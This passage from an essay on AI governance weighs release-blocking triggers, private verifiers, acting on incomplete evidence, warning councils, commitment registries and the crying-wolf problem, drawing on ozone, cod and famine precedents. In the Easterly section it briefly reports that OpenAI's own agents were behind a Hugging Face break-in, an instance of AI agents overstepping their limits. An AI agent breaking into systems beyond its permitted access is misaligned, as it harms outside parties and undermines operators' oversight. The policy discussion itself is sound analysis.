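All three bills give officials the power to block a model, but by Hashim and colleagues' account that power is discretionary, like European authorities' power over bank capital. A trigger would instead require the Commerce Secretary to block release when a model passed a set threshold, or to publish reasons for not doing so. A similar rule wouldn't have forced the Canadian minister to cut the cod quota in 1989, but it would have made the refusal harder to present as routine.

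Staffing may matter more than a framework's wording. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, says that testing before release under another proposed framework is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the people and tools to keep up. It adds that because there are roughly five leading companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

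Supporters of private verifiers reply that adequate tests don't exist yet, so the science has to develop quickly. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* makes this argument in defense of the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act. It is a reasonable argument for competition among testers, but without adequate tests it is also hard to judge whether a verifier is any good. The draft would require verifiers to report to CAISI at least twice a year, which is slow at the current pace of AI progress.

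Under the June draft, verifiers would have assessed cybersecurity, biological and similar weapons, and loss of control, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI framework FAQ* (2026). The list left out lost skills, fewer junior jobs and distress among chatbot users. A bill doesn't have to cover everything, but somebody else would have had to monitor these harms.

### Acting on incomplete evidence

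The International AI Safety Report calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be unnecessary or useless, while those that wait for strong evidence may act too late.

Waiting for stronger evidence can be reasonable, because a rule based on weak evidence may regulate the wrong thing and is hard to remove once companies have built departments around it. Several AI laws, for example, use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which measures how much computing went into a model rather than what it can do. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports independent verifiers, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place" won't work because the technology moves too fast.

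Kolt and colleagues argue that in some systems the case for intervention weakens as evidence accumulates. Closing borders at the start of a pandemic may contain it, but closing them two months later, when scientists know far more about the disease, may achieve little. An official who waits for certainty may therefore act too late.

The argument assumes that the opportunity is closing. This is plausible for stolen model weights, which nobody can take back. It is less clear for the junior programmer job market, where a government could probably subsidise training in 2029 about as well as in 2027. Officials also can't use the argument to tell which warnings are correct, and an official who accepted it for every possible hazard would never stop intervening.

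The ozone case gives some support both to waiting for better evidence and to acting early. Forecasts of the eventual loss shrank between 1979 and 1984, so advice to wait looked right. Then British scientists reported the Antarctic hole, which came from a process the forecasts had left out. By 1984 scientists had better evidence on the question they had asked, but it was still a bad guide to what would happen. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had confirmed the hole's cause, and they started with cuts they could tighten or reverse.

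Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency from 2021 to 2025, wants the federal government to act on weak signals. In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), she proposes a weekly council where security officials and technical leaders from AI companies would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities. Their classified assessment would go to one senior White House official, who would decide how to respond. Such a council would have real cases to review. OpenAI, for example, took several days to realise that its own agents were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

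The proposal fixes two common faults in the late cases by making someone responsible for the problem and keeping the figures current. But it relies on judgement, with no baseline or threshold, and outsiders couldn't check a classified assessment. Easterly's precedents, September 11, the Challenger, the 2008 crisis and Fukushima, were all disasters, so they can't show how often similar warnings weren't followed by one. A council that meets every week could easily concentrate on that week's incidents and miss a change that takes two years.

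Mengesha proposes requiring companies and governments to commit to a response before the evidence arrives. They would file plans in a public registry, stating what they would do in particular scenarios and at what threshold. A company could post a bond and lose it if it failed to act. In experiments Mengesha cites, players had to contribute to a common fund to avoid a catastrophe, and cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the catastrophic threshold was. Public plans might help, because part of the problem is not knowing what others will do.

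The older cases give reasons to doubt Mengesha's suggestion that transparency may be enough without legal commitments. The minister ignored the cod policy even though it was public, and Anthropic published its intention to pause and later withdrew it. The bond is more promising because a company that changed its mind would lose money, though companies would presumably lobby for small bonds and high thresholds.

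A less burdensome first step is to require information before restricting anything. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued for this in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), noting that companies hold much of the evidence that governments are told to wait for. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). Such a rule would give outsiders a record of automated research from before the speed-up became extreme, which nobody could collect afterward. If the worry about automated research proves wrong, the rule will have created some paperwork and perhaps exposed a few trade secrets.

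### The crying wolf problem

Luciano Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, argues that there is already too much urgent language about AI. Governments promised historic cooperation at Bletchley in 2023, then again at Seoul and Paris, and in 2026 eighty-eight countries and organisations adopted another non-binding declaration in New Delhi. Floridi compares this to a central bank that prints money without growth in output. As declarations multiply without more enforcement, each new one influences behaviour less.

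Floridi thinks the danger is real, unlike in a false alarm, and that people lose interest because no action follows the warning. He also thinks empty declarations can do harm by making people feel protected, which reduces the pressure for real rules.

Non-binding agreements can still be useful when they lead to binding ones. Floridi suggests four signs of this: a review or expiry date, a stated path to a binding agreement with a timetable, specific duties for named bodies, and some monitoring or reporting. An agreement with none of them is almost certainly a substitute for action. By these tests, he finds the main AI declarations are mostly substitutes for action, with the possible exception of the OECD's AI principles.

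There is little evidence that repeated warnings make officials less responsive. Floridi shows that declarations have multiplied, but not that each one made officials less responsive, and says the argument would fail if successive declarations made binding agreements more likely. The evidence from Somalia is mixed. Donors ignored warnings in 2011 that had come to seem routine, but in 2017 mostly the same donors responded quickly to similar warnings. Warnings seem able to regain credibility, although in Somalia this happened only after a famine.

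The four signs work better for the ozone layer, where they would have helped distinguish the Vienna Convention of 1985 from an empty declaration. The convention contained no cuts in CFCs, but it provided for later protocols, required countries to share their research and set up regular meetings. The governments that signed it also asked for talks on a CFC protocol with a target date of 1987, which they met.
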